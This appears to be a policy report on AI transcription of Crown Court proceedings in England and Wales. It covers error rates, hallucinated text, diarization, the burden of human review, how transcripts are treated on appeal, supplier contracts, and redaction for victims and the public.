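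Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, tested a later version of Whisper on people who were not professional speakers. Its error rate was 3.6 per cent on British volunteers reading sentences into a studio microphone, 22.2 per cent on real calls to a housing association in south-east Scotland, and 33.6 per cent on calls to an advice charity in the north-east.

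The accents cannot explain all of this. The callers were talking freely over phone and online connections, often about technical matters such as benefits, and the studio recordings may have been in Whisper's training data. Further training on 47 hours of the charity's calls reduced Whisper's error rate to 24.0 per cent. The MoJ has far more Crown Court audio than that, but would need accurate transcripts of it and permission to use such sensitive material.

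A test at the bank NatWest separated accent from sound quality. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, recorded 90 people asking questions about their finances in a quiet setting. They then added noise, echo and other voices to the same recordings. The averages across all the systems were:

| Sound | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0% |
| Echo | 9.8% |
| Background noise | 11.8% |
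| Telephone | 12.9% |
| Other people talking | 20.0% |
| Simulated poor devices and distant speakers | 28.6% |

In ten of the eleven setups they tested, error rates differed by no more than 3.3 percentage points between any two accent groups. Sound quality therefore mattered much more than accent, as the Irish testers also found. But the speakers read short questions from a script, and one group combined Welsh, Yorkshire, Northern Irish and other accents, which could hide a problem with any one of them.

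The eleventh setup shows that live transcription can be less accurate for Scottish speakers. When a model called Qwen3-ASR could use the whole recording, its error rate for Scottish speakers was 11.4 per cent, close to its rate for everyone else. When it had to process the audio in one-second pieces, as a live system might, its error rate for Scottish speakers rose to 22.2 per cent, while the rate for the other groups stayed at around 13 per cent. If HMCTS transcribes hearings live and its software has similar trouble, running the software again on the finished recording might give a fairer transcript.

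### Quiet and distressed witnesses

Researchers know much less about how accurately the software transcribes distressed speech. *BERSting at the Screams* (2025), which introduces a test set of emotional, shouted and distant speech, notes that little research has tried to make speech recognition more reliable on emotional speech. *ASR for Affective Speech* (2026) found more errors in emotional than in neutral speech, mostly wrong words rather than missing ones. But it used computer-generated voices, many of which expressed little emotion, so it is weak evidence of how accurately the software would transcribe a crying witness.

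The evidence on very quiet speech is better. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems that all had error rates of 2.5 per cent or less on normal speech. When people whispered, four of the systems left out 26 to 32 per cent of the words, while the others left out at most 3 per cent. The test used only 16 whispered clips, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is clear.

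One of the four missed words mainly because a separate program that detects when someone is speaking treated much of the whispering as silence. Relaxing that program's settings cut the missing words from 32.2 to 5.7 per cent. A court could make the same adjustment, but only if someone had noticed the problem. A missing answer is hard to spot in a transcript, and average accuracy would not reveal the problem if most of the test audio came from confident barristers.

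Accuracy might fall less for softly spoken witnesses in court than it does for whispered speech, because they are not quite whispering. HMCTS could check this using its own recordings of witnesses whom the judge asked to speak up.

### Who said what

*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) compared five systems for identifying who spoke when, using 196.6 hours of audio. The best had an error rate of 11.2 per cent, which covers speech it missed, speech it detected where there was none, and speech it attributed to the wrong person. Confusion between speakers was a particular problem in recordings with many people.

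The test closest to a trial used four Indian Supreme Court hearings, with between five and 23 speakers. In *Slots Are Not Speakers*, Menon, Nethil and Manohar (2026) started with a system that has labels for only four voices at a time. When someone stops talking, the system can give that person's label to the next speaker, so one label may cover several people even though the text looks orderly.

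The researchers grouped the words in each transcript by speaker label, matched the labels to the real speakers in the way that gave the fewest errors, and then counted the word errors. A correct word under the wrong name usually counts twice, as missing from one speaker and added to another. The original system had an error rate of 82.7 per cent, and about 40 per cent of its words were under the wrong speaker.

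The researchers then added a program that recognises each voice when the person speaks again. This reduced the error rate to 24.4 per cent and the share of words attributed to the wrong speaker to about 5 per cent. When people marked the speakers by hand, the error rate was still 15.9 per cent, so most of the remaining errors came from transcribing the words.

The improvement was large, but 5 per cent of a 45,000-word sitting is still 2,250 words attributed to the wrong speaker. The extra program also made speaker labelling slightly worse in the hearing with only five speakers. A Crown Court trial can easily have more than four speakers in a day, though the court could use the witness list to correct the labels.

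Buying the system with the fewest word errors would not necessarily solve this. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) tested current systems on conversations between several people, and the one with the fewest word errors was not the best at keeping track of speakers from one meeting to the next. That system still had a word error rate above 30 per cent in every condition, and two other systems exceeded 80 per cent in the hardest condition. People in court usually take turns, so error rates are probably lower for most of a trial, but they may be closer to these figures when a barrister and a witness argue.

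### What word error rate leaves out

Suppose a witness says, "Um, I did not see him leave." Each of the transcripts below contains one mistake.

| Transcript | Speaker shown | Word error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| I did not see him leave | Witness | 1 in 7 (14.3%) | None |
| Um, I did see him leave | Witness | 1 in 7 (14.3%) | Reverses the answer |
| Um, I did not see Tim leave | Witness | 1 in 7 (14.3%) | Changes who the answer is about |
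| Um, I did not see him leave | Barrister | 0 | Gives the evidence to the wrong person |

The first mistake may not be one, because many transcripts leave out "um" on purpose and the score depends on whether the correct transcript includes it. Torgbi and colleagues found that many of the differences their test counted as errors were harmless, such as "whiskey" for "whisky". In another case, a speaker made a slip and corrected it. The human transcript left out the slip, so the test penalised two versions of the software for including it. A court would want to keep some of these corrections, because a witness who says "Tuesday, sorry, Wednesday" may be questioned about it later.

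In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of transcript quality with people's judgments and found that word error rate agreed with those judgments least. They recommend counting wrong characters instead of wrong words, and also measuring how close the transcript is in meaning to a correct reference version.

Counting characters would not help much with the witness's answer, which has 26 letters and spaces. Losing "um" removes three of them and would give an error rate of 11.5 per cent. Losing "not" removes four and would give a rate of 15.4 per cent, although only this second error changes the evidence.

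Measures based on meaning can do better. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) proposes one for conversations that penalises a lost negation more heavily than word error rate does, and an added filler word less. Some of the measures listed in *WER is Unaware* (2025) and *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) give important words more weight. If "not" had a weight of ten, "um" a weight of zero and every other word a weight of one, losing "not" would give an error rate of 67 per cent and losing "um" would give zero. But someone has to choose the weights, and a different choice could change which system scores best.

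It would be simpler for a court to count serious mistakes separately. *Beyond WER* (2026), a paper on software that takes notes for doctors, measures the share of conversations in which at least one important negation is wrong, such as "fever" for "no fever". That measure would not work for a whole day in court, because almost every transcript might contain at least one such mistake, and software that reduced the number from ten to two would score the same.

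HMCTS could instead report the share of negations that the software gets wrong. If one word in 100 is a negation, a 45,000-word sitting contains 450. At the Irish error rate, about ten of these would be wrong if mistakes were spread evenly. A person could check the negations against the recording far more quickly than the whole transcript, but would also have to look for places where the software had dropped a "not".

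Names, numbers and dates need their own error counts too. Haq and colleagues found that systems confused "60" with "sixteen" or "six", which in sentencing remarks could turn a 60-month prison sentence into 16 months. There should also be separate counts for words attributed to the wrong speaker and words that nobody said. HMCTS would learn most by reporting all these counts separately for sentencing remarks, barristers' speeches and cross-examination.

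## Errors, human review and the legal standing of a machine transcript

Speech recognition software sometimes writes a fluent sentence when nobody has spoken. This error, called a hallucination, is harder to catch than a misspelt name because the sentence gives a reader no reason to doubt it. The Ministry of Justice has said that people would have to review AI transcripts before the courts provide them widely. It has not explained who would review them, whether the reviewers would listen to the recording, or what weight an appeal court would give a reviewed transcript.

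### How software comes to write words nobody said

Most of the published research is on OpenAI's Whisper, which the Surrey team also tested. One part of Whisper, the encoder, turns up to 30 seconds of audio into numbers. Another part, the decoder, writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

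$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid a) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, a)$$

Here *a* is the audio and *w* with the subscript *t* is the token in position *t*. Each token therefore depends on both the audio and the tokens before it. When a witness speaks clearly, the audio mostly determines the next word. Silence or noise gives the decoder almost no information, so it continues with whatever words usually follow. A typical result is "thank you for watching". The decoder should stop instead, but *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) argues that stopping is what it does worst.

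To guard against this, Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and by default it can discard the text if the estimate is above 60 per cent. But *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) points out that the decoder that invents the text also makes the estimate. In the paper's tests with the safeguard on, the large-v3 version still produced text for 44 per cent of clips in one collection of everyday sounds, 76 per cent in a collection of city noises and 21 per cent in a third.

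Zolkepli's rates are higher, probably because the settings differed. The same version produced words for 62 per cent of clips of quiet room tone, 97 per cent of music clips and 90 per cent of clips of other sounds.

None of those clips contained speech, so the rates cannot predict how often a trial transcript would include an invented sentence. Zolkepli also searched real recordings for two obvious signs of error, which were words where a separate program detected no speech and a token repeated at least six times in a row.

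| Recordings | Share of clips with either sign |
|---|---|
| YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| Meetings, recorded from a distance | 2.94% |
| Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 0.41% |
| Company conference calls | 0.39% |
| Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |

A Crown Court trial probably falls between the meetings and the parliamentary speeches, but the rate for meetings is almost 60 times the rate for speeches. The search would also have missed an invented phrase in the middle of real speech. The two YouTube rows suggest that testing the software on short extracts of continuous speech could mislead HMCTS, because it would leave out the pauses in which most of these errors occur. Hearings have plenty of pauses, for example while a witness reads a document.

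Pauses may also make errors more common for some speakers than others. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 per cent of these invented passages were harmful, for example because they described violence. Speakers who paused for longer had more invented passages in their transcripts. Distressed witnesses may also pause for a long time, though the researchers did not test this.

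Long files need particular care. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that hallucinations rise noticeably once a file exceeds 30 seconds, the length Whisper decodes at a time. Adjusting Whisper's settings helped only a little.

### The cost of making the software quieter

Developers can reduce these errors, but the software may then leave out real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the activity inside Whisper's decoder when noises led to invented text with its activity when noises correctly led to none. They then subtracted the main differences while the software was running. When they did this only for segments that Whisper had already flagged as possibly silent, the average hallucination rate across three sizes of model fell from 31.3 to 3.7 per cent. But the software then rejected between 0.4 and 10 per cent of clips of people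 reading audiobooks, depending on the model and the test.

Zolkepli found the same problem in a version of Whisper that other developers had trained on audio without speech. It wrote words for only 17 per cent of the room-tone clips, but it recovered just 41 per cent of the spoken phrases, compared with 70 per cent for the standard large-v3. It also produced nothing for 58 per cent of clips with repeated speech, so in court it could miss a witness saying "no, no, no".

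Better training can reduce both invented and missing speech. Zolkepli added recordings in which a synthetic voice spoke the phrases Whisper tends to invent, so that the software learned when to write them as well as when not to. The best version wrote words for 2.4 per cent of the room-tone clips and recovered 83 per cent of the spoken phrases, but on real recordings without speech it wrote words 48 per cent of the time. HMCTS should therefore count missing speech as well as invented speech, or it could choose software that seems safe only because it writes less.

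These rates may not apply to Justice Transcribe, because the MoJ has not published which model it uses. Other designs can also produce text that is disconnected from the audio. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, studied two speech recognisers unrelated to Whisper. When they bypassed the last stage of audio processing, the text changed on nearly every recording, while bypassing a middle stage had little effect. They present this as a condition that makes hallucination possible, not as a full explanation of it.

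### Summaries and invented cases

Brian Thornton criticised the Crown Court study, citing Law Commission research on lawyers who had relied on cases that AI invented, The Justice Gap reported. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the judiciary's guidance defines AI hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results that AI models generate". This definition encourages comparisons like Thornton's because it covers almost any mistake.

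The comparison is a fair warning about failing to check, but the two kinds of error have different causes and need different checks. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a supporting case may get a plausible name and citation for a case that does not exist. No recording is involved, and anyone can discover the mistake by looking for the case in a law library. Only someone who remembers the hearing or listens to the relevant part of the recording can detect a false sentence in a transcript.

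Summaries can introduce errors even when the transcript is perfect, because a language model has to choose what matters and reword it. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 AI tools that write up medical appointments. The tests used two simulated conversations, and all 20 tools had some problem with accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). This is good evidence against relying on a summary of a trial, but it does not show how often the underlying transcripts were wrong.

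The boundary is becoming less clear because some transcription products now use a language model to tidy the text or fill gaps. HMCTS could avoid some of the risk by giving victims the text produced before that step.

### What social workers found

The best British evidence on how people check AI records is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 people from spring to autumn 2025, mostly social workers who had used transcription tools. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that works on social care law.

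Most of the social workers liked the tools. In CELCIS's webinar on children's services, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the researcher Oliver Bruff said that some halved the time they spent producing documents, while others only occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several could finish work on time for the first time in years.

They also found serious errors. One draft record described suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker removed the passage before filing the record. Other drafts had the wrong people's names, or recorded remarks about pets and the weather instead of parents' arguments that were distressing a child.

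Every council expected the social worker to check the draft, but they had no shared idea of what checking involved. Some people spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes, while others went through the draft line by line and saved no time. Nobody Bruff's team interviewed believed errors were getting into their own records, but some worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' work. Some interviewees were presumably too confident about their own checking.

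The study cannot show how common the errors are, because the sample was small and the researchers did not compare records with recordings. But it shows that required reviews can range from a careful comparison to a quick skim. Natalie Byrom cited the research in the *Law Gazette* as a reason to keep a person involved in legally significant transcription. The findings also support specifying what that person must do. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) that employers must protect the time staff need for review instead of counting all of it as time saved.

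The public also seems to care whether someone checks an AI tool's notes. Jed Meers of the University of York told the same webinar about an experiment in which English carers read one of three descriptions of a care assessment. Ratings were much lower on almost every question when an AI tool took the notes and the description did not mention a check. When it did mention one, carers rated the process as more transparent than when the social worker took notes by hand, though they were less comfortable about privacy.

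### Whether checking cancels the saving

A court transcript needs a stricter check than most of the checks that social workers described. Two minutes is not enough time to compare the transcript of an hour's evidence with the recording.

**Illustration, using assumed times.** Suppose typing takes five hours for each hour of audio, as one supplier has said, and checking a machine's draft takes one and a half. The labour then falls by 70 per cent:

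$$1 - \frac{1.5}{5} = 0.70$$

The saving shrinks as the number of errors grows. If the checker listens once at normal speed and spends 15 seconds correcting each wrong word, an hour of audio with 10,800 words would take an hour to check, plus 27 minutes for each 1% of words that are wrong. The 15 seconds is an assumption that no published measurement supports.

| Word error rate of the draft | Errors in an hour of audio | Time to check | Labour saved |
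|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 54 | 1 hour 14 minutes | 75% |
| 1.1% | 119 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 70% |
| 2.2% (the Irish test) | 238 | 1 hour 59 minutes | 60% |
| 5% | 540 | 3 hours 15 minutes | 35% |
| 11.6% (the Surrey test) | 1,253 | 6 hours 13 minutes | None |

On these assumptions, checking takes as long as typing once the error rate reaches about 9 per cent. If each correction took 30 seconds instead of 15, the saving at the Irish error rate would fall from 60 per cent to 40 per cent.

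Audio quality would vary during a real trial. If a fifth of the audio were so poor that someone had to type it from scratch, and the rest took an hour and a half to check per hour of audio, the average would be 2.2 hours and the time saved 56 per cent. Proper review can therefore still save time, provided the sound is reasonably clear.

HMCTS may want to save more by asking people to check only the doubtful passages. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest flagging uncertain segments for review instead of deleting them. This would help with speech that the software marks as possibly missed, but it would not catch made-up text that the software rated as certain.

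Asking a chatbot to find the errors would not solve this either. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested language models as detectors of Whisper's hallucinations. With the correct transcript to compare against, the best result was 58.7 per cent on a score that combines how many hallucinations a detector finds with how often its warnings are right. Without the correct transcript, which a court would not yet have, the score fell to 32.8 per cent. *HALAS* (2026), which introduces a set of natural recordings with hallucinations marked by people, also found that hallucinations were difficult to detect automatically.

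Someone should listen to the whole recording when a transcript may support an appeal. HMCTS could test how well this check works by planting known errors in a few drafts and counting how many the checkers find.

### The warning about family courts

Checking a transcript properly requires a recording. In September 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE warned that social workers' transcription tools posed "significant risks" to family justice, partly because some of them delete the audio within 30 days as standard. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reported that Ellen Lefley, the charity's deputy legal director, gave the example of a record that wrongly attributes suicidal thoughts to a parent. If a council relied on that record in care proceedings and the parent denied having said what it contained, the court would have no recording to settle the dispute.

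Lefley also described the opposite danger, which lawyers call the liar's dividend. A parent who really did say something damaging could blame the software, knowing nobody could prove otherwise.

JUSTICE warned of possible harm, and Hilborne's article mentions no case in which a family court relied on an invented statement. But the records are reaching the courts. According to a lecture that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) published in April, court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use these tools.

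The Crown Court is in a better position because DARTS keeps the audio. According to Lefley, the police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress the importance of keeping original audio when they use AI transcription. But the audio is only useful if people can access it. A victim who thinks a transcript misquotes her needs a judge's permission to hear the recording, so HMCTS would have to give her a simpler way to ask someone to check the passage.

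### What an appeal court uses a transcript for

In an appeal against conviction, the Court of Appeal decides whether the conviction is unsafe, normally without hearing the trial again. Appellants often argue that the trial judge misdirected the jury or admitted evidence that the jury should not have heard. The appeal judges read the relevant rulings, the summing-up and any evidence in dispute. In an appeal against sentence, they mainly need the sentencing remarks.

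Small errors can therefore matter a great deal. If a judge tells jurors that they must not hold a defendant's silence against him, and the software drops the "not", the transcript will show a serious misdirection that never happened. The software could also hide a real misdirection. Speech recognition tends to produce familiar phrases, and judges give many of the same directions in every trial. If a judge accidentally left out a word, the software might restore the usual wording and hide a good ground of appeal. A human typist could make the same mistake, but can replay the passage to check it.

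People who dispute a typed transcript in England and Wales can ask the transcription company to compare the passage with the recording. For some transcripts, including many summings-up, the judge also reads the text before its release. These checks work only if somebody notices the error. A barrister who was at the trial may notice it, but a new lawyer who takes over for the appeal has no memory of what people said.

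On 23 July 2026 Indiana's Court of Appeals complained about errors in the official transcript of a drug dealer's trial and suggested that generative AI may have helped to produce it. Some typing errors changed the meaning of the testimony. The transcript also attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the judge and an objection, presumably from the defence, to the bailiff, according to Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc.* (2026).

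According to Language Log, the court reporter almost certainly used speech recognition for a draft and failed to correct it. The court could still decide the appeal, probably because the context made the worst mistakes obvious. Readers can tell that a bailiff did not object to evidence, but a wrong date would have been much harder to spot.

American lawyers are supposed to correct transcripts as well, but many do not bother or cannot remember what people said, according to Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026). Indiana's rules require the reporter to keep grammatical mistakes and changes of thought, and allow the label "indiscernible" for speech that nobody can make out (Indiana Courts' *Indiana Rules of Appellate Procedure*). That label shows an appeal lawyer where to check the recording. HMCTS could require Justice Transcribe to mark unclear speech the same way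 instead of filling in a guess.

### The government's answers in January 2026

An MP asked the MoJ how it would identify, challenge and correct errors in AI transcripts of criminal proceedings. On 20 January Sackman replied that any work to provide AI transcripts more widely would "establish robust processes" for all three, but she did not describe the processes.

The MP had also asked whether AI transcripts would have the same evidential status as human ones in appeals and in judicial review, where a court examines whether a public body or lower court acted lawfully. Sackman answered on 23 January that HMCTS would first have to ensure "appropriate human manual review" and define the transcripts' evidential status. She gave no timetable, and HMCTS does not appear to have published a definition since.

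These answers are sensible as conditions, but they leave the difficult decisions unresolved. "Manual review" could mean listening to the whole hearing or just reading the text for obvious mistakes, and the illustration above shows how much the cost depends on this. Corrections would also have to reach everyone who already has a copy. Otherwise, a victim and an appeal lawyer could have different versions of the same answer.

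The evidential status of a machine transcript may be easier to settle than it seems, because HMCTS already treats the recording as the official record. A transcript, whether produced by a machine or a person, is a convenient way to read that recording. If a trained person has checked a machine's draft against all of the audio, there is little reason to trust it less than a transcript typed by a person. HMCTS could record on the front page who did the check and how.

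Unchecked drafts could have a lower status, as they would under Ireland's plan to use AI text for searching recordings. HMCTS could let a victim read a clearly marked draft for her own use and require a checked version for an appeal. This would be much cheaper, but an error in the draft might mislead her about what a witness said. The draft would still need redaction before release.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which makes the rules for criminal courts, could settle some of this. The Law Gazette reported that in *Rex v FGD* in 2026, the Court of Appeal urged the committee, prosecutors and police chiefs to address the use of AI in criminal proceedings. The case was about a complainant's use of AI to prepare for a rape trial, not transcripts.

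### The barristers at Southwark

Some lawyers are not waiting for an official service. Six barristers appearing before Judge Nicholas Rimmer at Southwark Crown Court got permission to record a trial in September 2026. They wanted to concentrate on the evidence, some of it about technical exhibits, and still have an accurate note of it.

Rimmer said he had made the arrangement only because the Crown Court, unlike courts in Australia, did not offer lawyers reliable daily transcripts. He expected it to improve the accuracy of what the barristers told the court about the evidence. According to Rose, he would welcome the day when "accurate daily automated transcripts" were available to all professional court users.

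Under the judge's conditions, the barristers may use the recordings only for trial work and preparation, and must not share them. The device must transcribe without an internet connection, unless a barrister uploads the audio to Plaud.ai, the only outside service whose security the judge had been able to consider. Uploads must be encrypted, kept out of cloud storage and removed from Plaud immediately afterwards. Nobody may make the recordings available to train a large language model, and the barristers must delete them as soon as practicable after the trial.

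Rose's article mentions no accuracy standard and no requirement to check the text. Notes can reasonably go without either, because the barristers heard the evidence and their opponents can correct them in court. If two of the six transcripts disagree, the court can check its own recording, which will still exist after the barristers have deleted theirs.

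## Who may see transcripts, and the contracts due in 2027

The Ministry of Justice's agreement with its transcription companies ends on 30 June 2027, soon after victims are due to get free sentencing remarks. Byrom argues that the high fees are "neither inevitable nor accidental" and result from the way HMCTS buys transcripts. HMCTS pays for the transcripts the courts need, while everyone else pays the company at commercial rates. Software could make typing much cheaper without changing that arrangement. It also would not settle who may read a transcript or what must be removed from it first.

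### What the suppliers have to do

According to the Ministry of Justice's *Framework for Court Reporting & Transcription (CRT) Services* (2022), about £17.9m of the estimated £21.5m contract value was for producing transcripts from recordings. The rest was for live transcription and for stenographers and note-takers at hearings. For each transcript made from a recording, the supplier must produce the text, apply any reporting restrictions and get the necessary approvals. The price per folio covers all of this, and the notice gives no separate price for redaction.

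Suppliers must also keep court data in the UK. This protects sensitive evidence, but it rules out cheaper typists abroad and any speech recognition service that runs on foreign servers.

Eight companies won places on the framework, according to the Ministry of Justice (2023). For the first contracts, the ministry planned to give price 27 per cent of the marks, technical quality 63 per cent and social value 10 per cent. It also planned to limit each company to one regional Crown Court contract. This reduced the ministry's dependence on any single firm, but left requesters in each region with only one supplier.

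Suppliers charge the same for a folio whether a person types it from scratch or corrects a machine's draft. A supplier that started using speech recognition could therefore keep the whole saving until the next round of bidding. If HMCTS provided drafts from Justice Transcribe, it would need to agree a lower rate for checking them, or victims might keep paying the typing rate.

### The search for new contracts

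The ministry has planned to replace its existing contracts at least twice. It first intended to open bidding in October 2024 and start new contracts in January 2025, but withdrew that plan (Ministry of Justice, 2026). The existing contracts ran for two years with an option for two more, so the ministry presumably extended them instead.

The second plan appears in the Ministry of Justice's July 2025 notice, *Court Reporting and Transcription*, which proposed contracts worth £20.4m before VAT, from October 2026 to September 2029. The ministry expected to invite bids on 20 October 2025, but its list of notices for the contract still showed no invitation in December. In April 2026, the Law Gazette understood that renewal would come in 2027.

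The July notice does not mention AI. It covers the same services as before and classifies some of the work as "typing services". Early notices are short, so the full tender documents could still include terms on AI. But the estimated value is £6.8m a year, up from £5.4m in the 2022 estimate. The ministry may have allowed for inflation or more free transcripts, but it does not seem to have expected software to cut the bill soon.

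HMCTS has not said when its accuracy study will finish. If the ministry signs three-year contracts in mid-2027 on the present terms, it could be paying typing prices until 2030, even if the study finds the software accurate enough. It could avoid this by including in the contracts a rate for checking machine drafts, or the right to end the typing work early.

### Byrom's three options

Byrom's first option is for HMCTS to pay for the transcripts that members of the public request. Ministers could do this under the existing contracts. Sackman told Parliament in February 2025 that suppliers had produced 45,178 court and tribunal transcripts in 2024, at an average of £117 an order before VAT. If each transcript was a separate order, the total was:

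$$45{,}178 \times £117 \approx £5.3\text{m}$$

Suppliers produced about £5.3m worth of transcripts in 2024. HMCTS already pays for some of these, so taking on the public's share would have cost it less than that. The low average cost per transcript shows that most orders were short. If transcripts were free, people would order longer ones, and transcripts of about 700 complete ten-day trials, at £7,500 each, would cost as much as the entire 2024 output.

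Byrom doubts that the Treasury would approve this, but says it is disingenuous to claim that the option does not exist. A narrower version would be cheaper. According to Westminster Brief, Robbie Moore told MPs in March 2026 that courts can already order a transcript at public expense for someone who cannot afford it, if the interests of justice require it. Ministers could extend this provision to victims who need the record for their recovery. Juliana Terlizzi, who was too ill to work, might then have qualified.

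The second option is to put every transcript that suppliers have produced into a public repository. Byrom suggests the National Archives, which already publishes case law and holds some transcripts. Nobody would have to pay for the same typing twice, and the companies would lose only their income from copies. But this would not have helped Terlizzi or Terry Louch, because nobody seems to have ordered transcripts of their trials before they did.

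Redaction would also make the repository more expensive than it sounds. A transcript that is safe to give to a barrister may not be safe to put online, so someone would have to check it again before it was published. A repository open only to people with permission would need less redaction but would be less useful to the public.

Byrom's third option is to write public access into the next contracts. HMCTS could require suppliers to publish their Crown Court prices, deliver a second copy ready for publication, and charge less for correcting a machine's draft. Companies would include the extra work in their bids, so somebody would still have to pay for it. But this is the only one of the three that could lower the price of a transcript nobody has ordered before.

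It is also the option with a deadline. Byrom wrote in March 2026 that consultation had to start immediately. The ministry had invited suppliers to a two-hour session in August 2025, but the notice for that session does not mention victims, journalists or researchers. Moore suggested a legal duty on courts to provide transcripts, with funding for the contracts. A future minister would find that harder to drop, but the Commons has already rejected much smaller duties.

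### Redacting a rape trial

A complainant in a rape case has lifelong anonymity from the moment anyone makes the allegation, even if the defendant is acquitted. The law bans publishing anything likely to lead the public to identify her. She can give up this protection, as Terlizzi did, but only for herself. Preparing a transcript for publication therefore takes several steps.

1. The redactor finds out which restrictions apply. Anonymity for the complainant is automatic, but the judge may also have protected a child witness or a frightened adult, or postponed reporting until a related trial is over. DARTS now displays reporting restrictions clearly, according to HMCTS, but the redactor may still need to read the order itself.
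2. They decide what each reader may have. The complainant can see her own name in her own copy, but that copy may identify another victim. A version for the internet has to protect everyone covered by a restriction.
3. They remove names, addresses, dates of birth and other direct identifiers, and replace each protected name with the same label throughout, so that readers can still follow the evidence.
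4. They read the whole text again for indirect clues, and compare them with what newspapers and websites have already published.
5. Where the judge has asked to approve the transcript, the supplier sends it to the court before release.

The fourth step is the hardest, because combined details can reveal who someone is ("jigsaw" identification). **Suppose, with invented figures,** that a transcript describes the complainant as a 34-year-old nurse with twins, in a town of 40,000 adults. If one adult in 100 is a nurse, one in 40 is 34 and one in 50 has twins, and these facts are unrelated, the number of people who would match by chance is:

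$$40{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{40} \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.2$$

The complainant is therefore probably the only person in town who fits the description, although the transcript never names her. Sometimes a single detail is enough to identify a complainant. If a newspaper has named the defendant and the transcript says that he was married to the complainant, his neighbours will know who she is.

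Software that removes names would miss both examples. It could also miss a name that the transcription software got wrong. If "Carys" came out as "Paris", a search for "Carys" would not find it, but a friend reading the passage might still recognise her. Removing every name would remove too much, because the public is normally entitled to know who the judge and the defendant were.

A more capable language model could flag combinations of details that might identify someone, which would save the redactor some time. But it would lack the local knowledge of people in the town, and one missed clue could permanently reveal a woman's identity. Jake Richards told MPs that redaction often needs legal advice as well, according to Parallel Parliament.

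Experience with real transcripts supports his caution. Open Justice UK, a different group from Charlotte Meijer's Open Justice For All, buys transcripts of grooming gang trials and plans to publish them. Many of those it received contained survivors' names, according to melisactu's *Where are the transcripts*, a July 2025 post on the group's newsletter. The group also found place names, descriptions of housing and car models that together could identify someone. It was looking for media lawyers to redact the transcripts, and described its talks with them as lengthy and expensive.

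This seems odd, given that suppliers have to apply reporting restrictions. The likely explanation is that the law restricts what people publish, so a company can supply a fuller text to someone who has the court's permission. The buyer then has to make the text safe to publish, which is a lot to ask of volunteers.

### Who may have transcripts in bulk

By July 2025 Open Justice UK had identified about 90 trials of 385 people and obtained 20 sets of sentencing remarks, covering 55 of those people. Courts had refused all its early requests for complete trial transcripts. One court told the group to ask for sentencing remarks instead, then refused those too. In April 2025 a judge turned down a request for a trial transcript as "contrary to the public interest", as Peters reported in *Judge rejects ‘not appropriate’ release of grooming gang trial transcript* (2025).

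The group said the refusals stopped after Robert Jenrick, then shadow justice secretary, intervened, though some courts still did not reply. Under the Criminal Procedure Rules, access to the record of a public hearing should not depend on which politician supports the request.

Under the contracts, suppliers need approval from HMCTS to provide transcripts in bulk or as a standing order. Sackman said in April 2026 that HMCTS considers whether a request is legal, secure, proportionate and consistent with the transcripts' original purpose, and whether it carries "operational and reputational risk". That last test is worrying because research showing that courts treat people unfairly would harm the courts' reputation.

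Outsiders cannot check how HMCTS applies these tests. According to Sackman, it keeps no central record of whose requests it has approved or refused, and it does not record its reasons for refusing. She said in another answer the same day that it also has no central count of the bulk requests suppliers have reported to it.

Researchers could use thousands of sentencing remarks to compare how judges explain sentences for similar crimes, and transcripts of complete trials to study how barristers question rape complainants. A journalist could look for the same police failure in different towns. This work needs large collections of transcripts, which are impractical to assemble when each one needs its own form and payment.

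The same collections would let people build profiles. An employer could search for a job applicant's name and find evidence she gave as a witness years ago, or a law firm could analyse how a judge responds to particular arguments.

AI developers could use accurate transcripts paired with recordings to train speech recognition, and the legal arguments in them to help train a language model. The MoJ might want the same material to improve Justice Transcribe. But a model can memorise passages and repeat them, and deleting the original file does not remove them from the model.

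Byrom points out that the present contracts already allow bulk access for anyone with enough money and HMCTS's approval. Price is a poor safeguard, because a large AI company could afford £5.3m, roughly the cost of all the transcripts produced in 2024, while most researchers could not, and copies would cost much less. Byrom wants transparent decisions on bulk access and penalties for misuse. Byrom also wants to bring back, in a stronger form, the ministry's Senior Data Governance Panel, which gave independent advice on the use of justice data.

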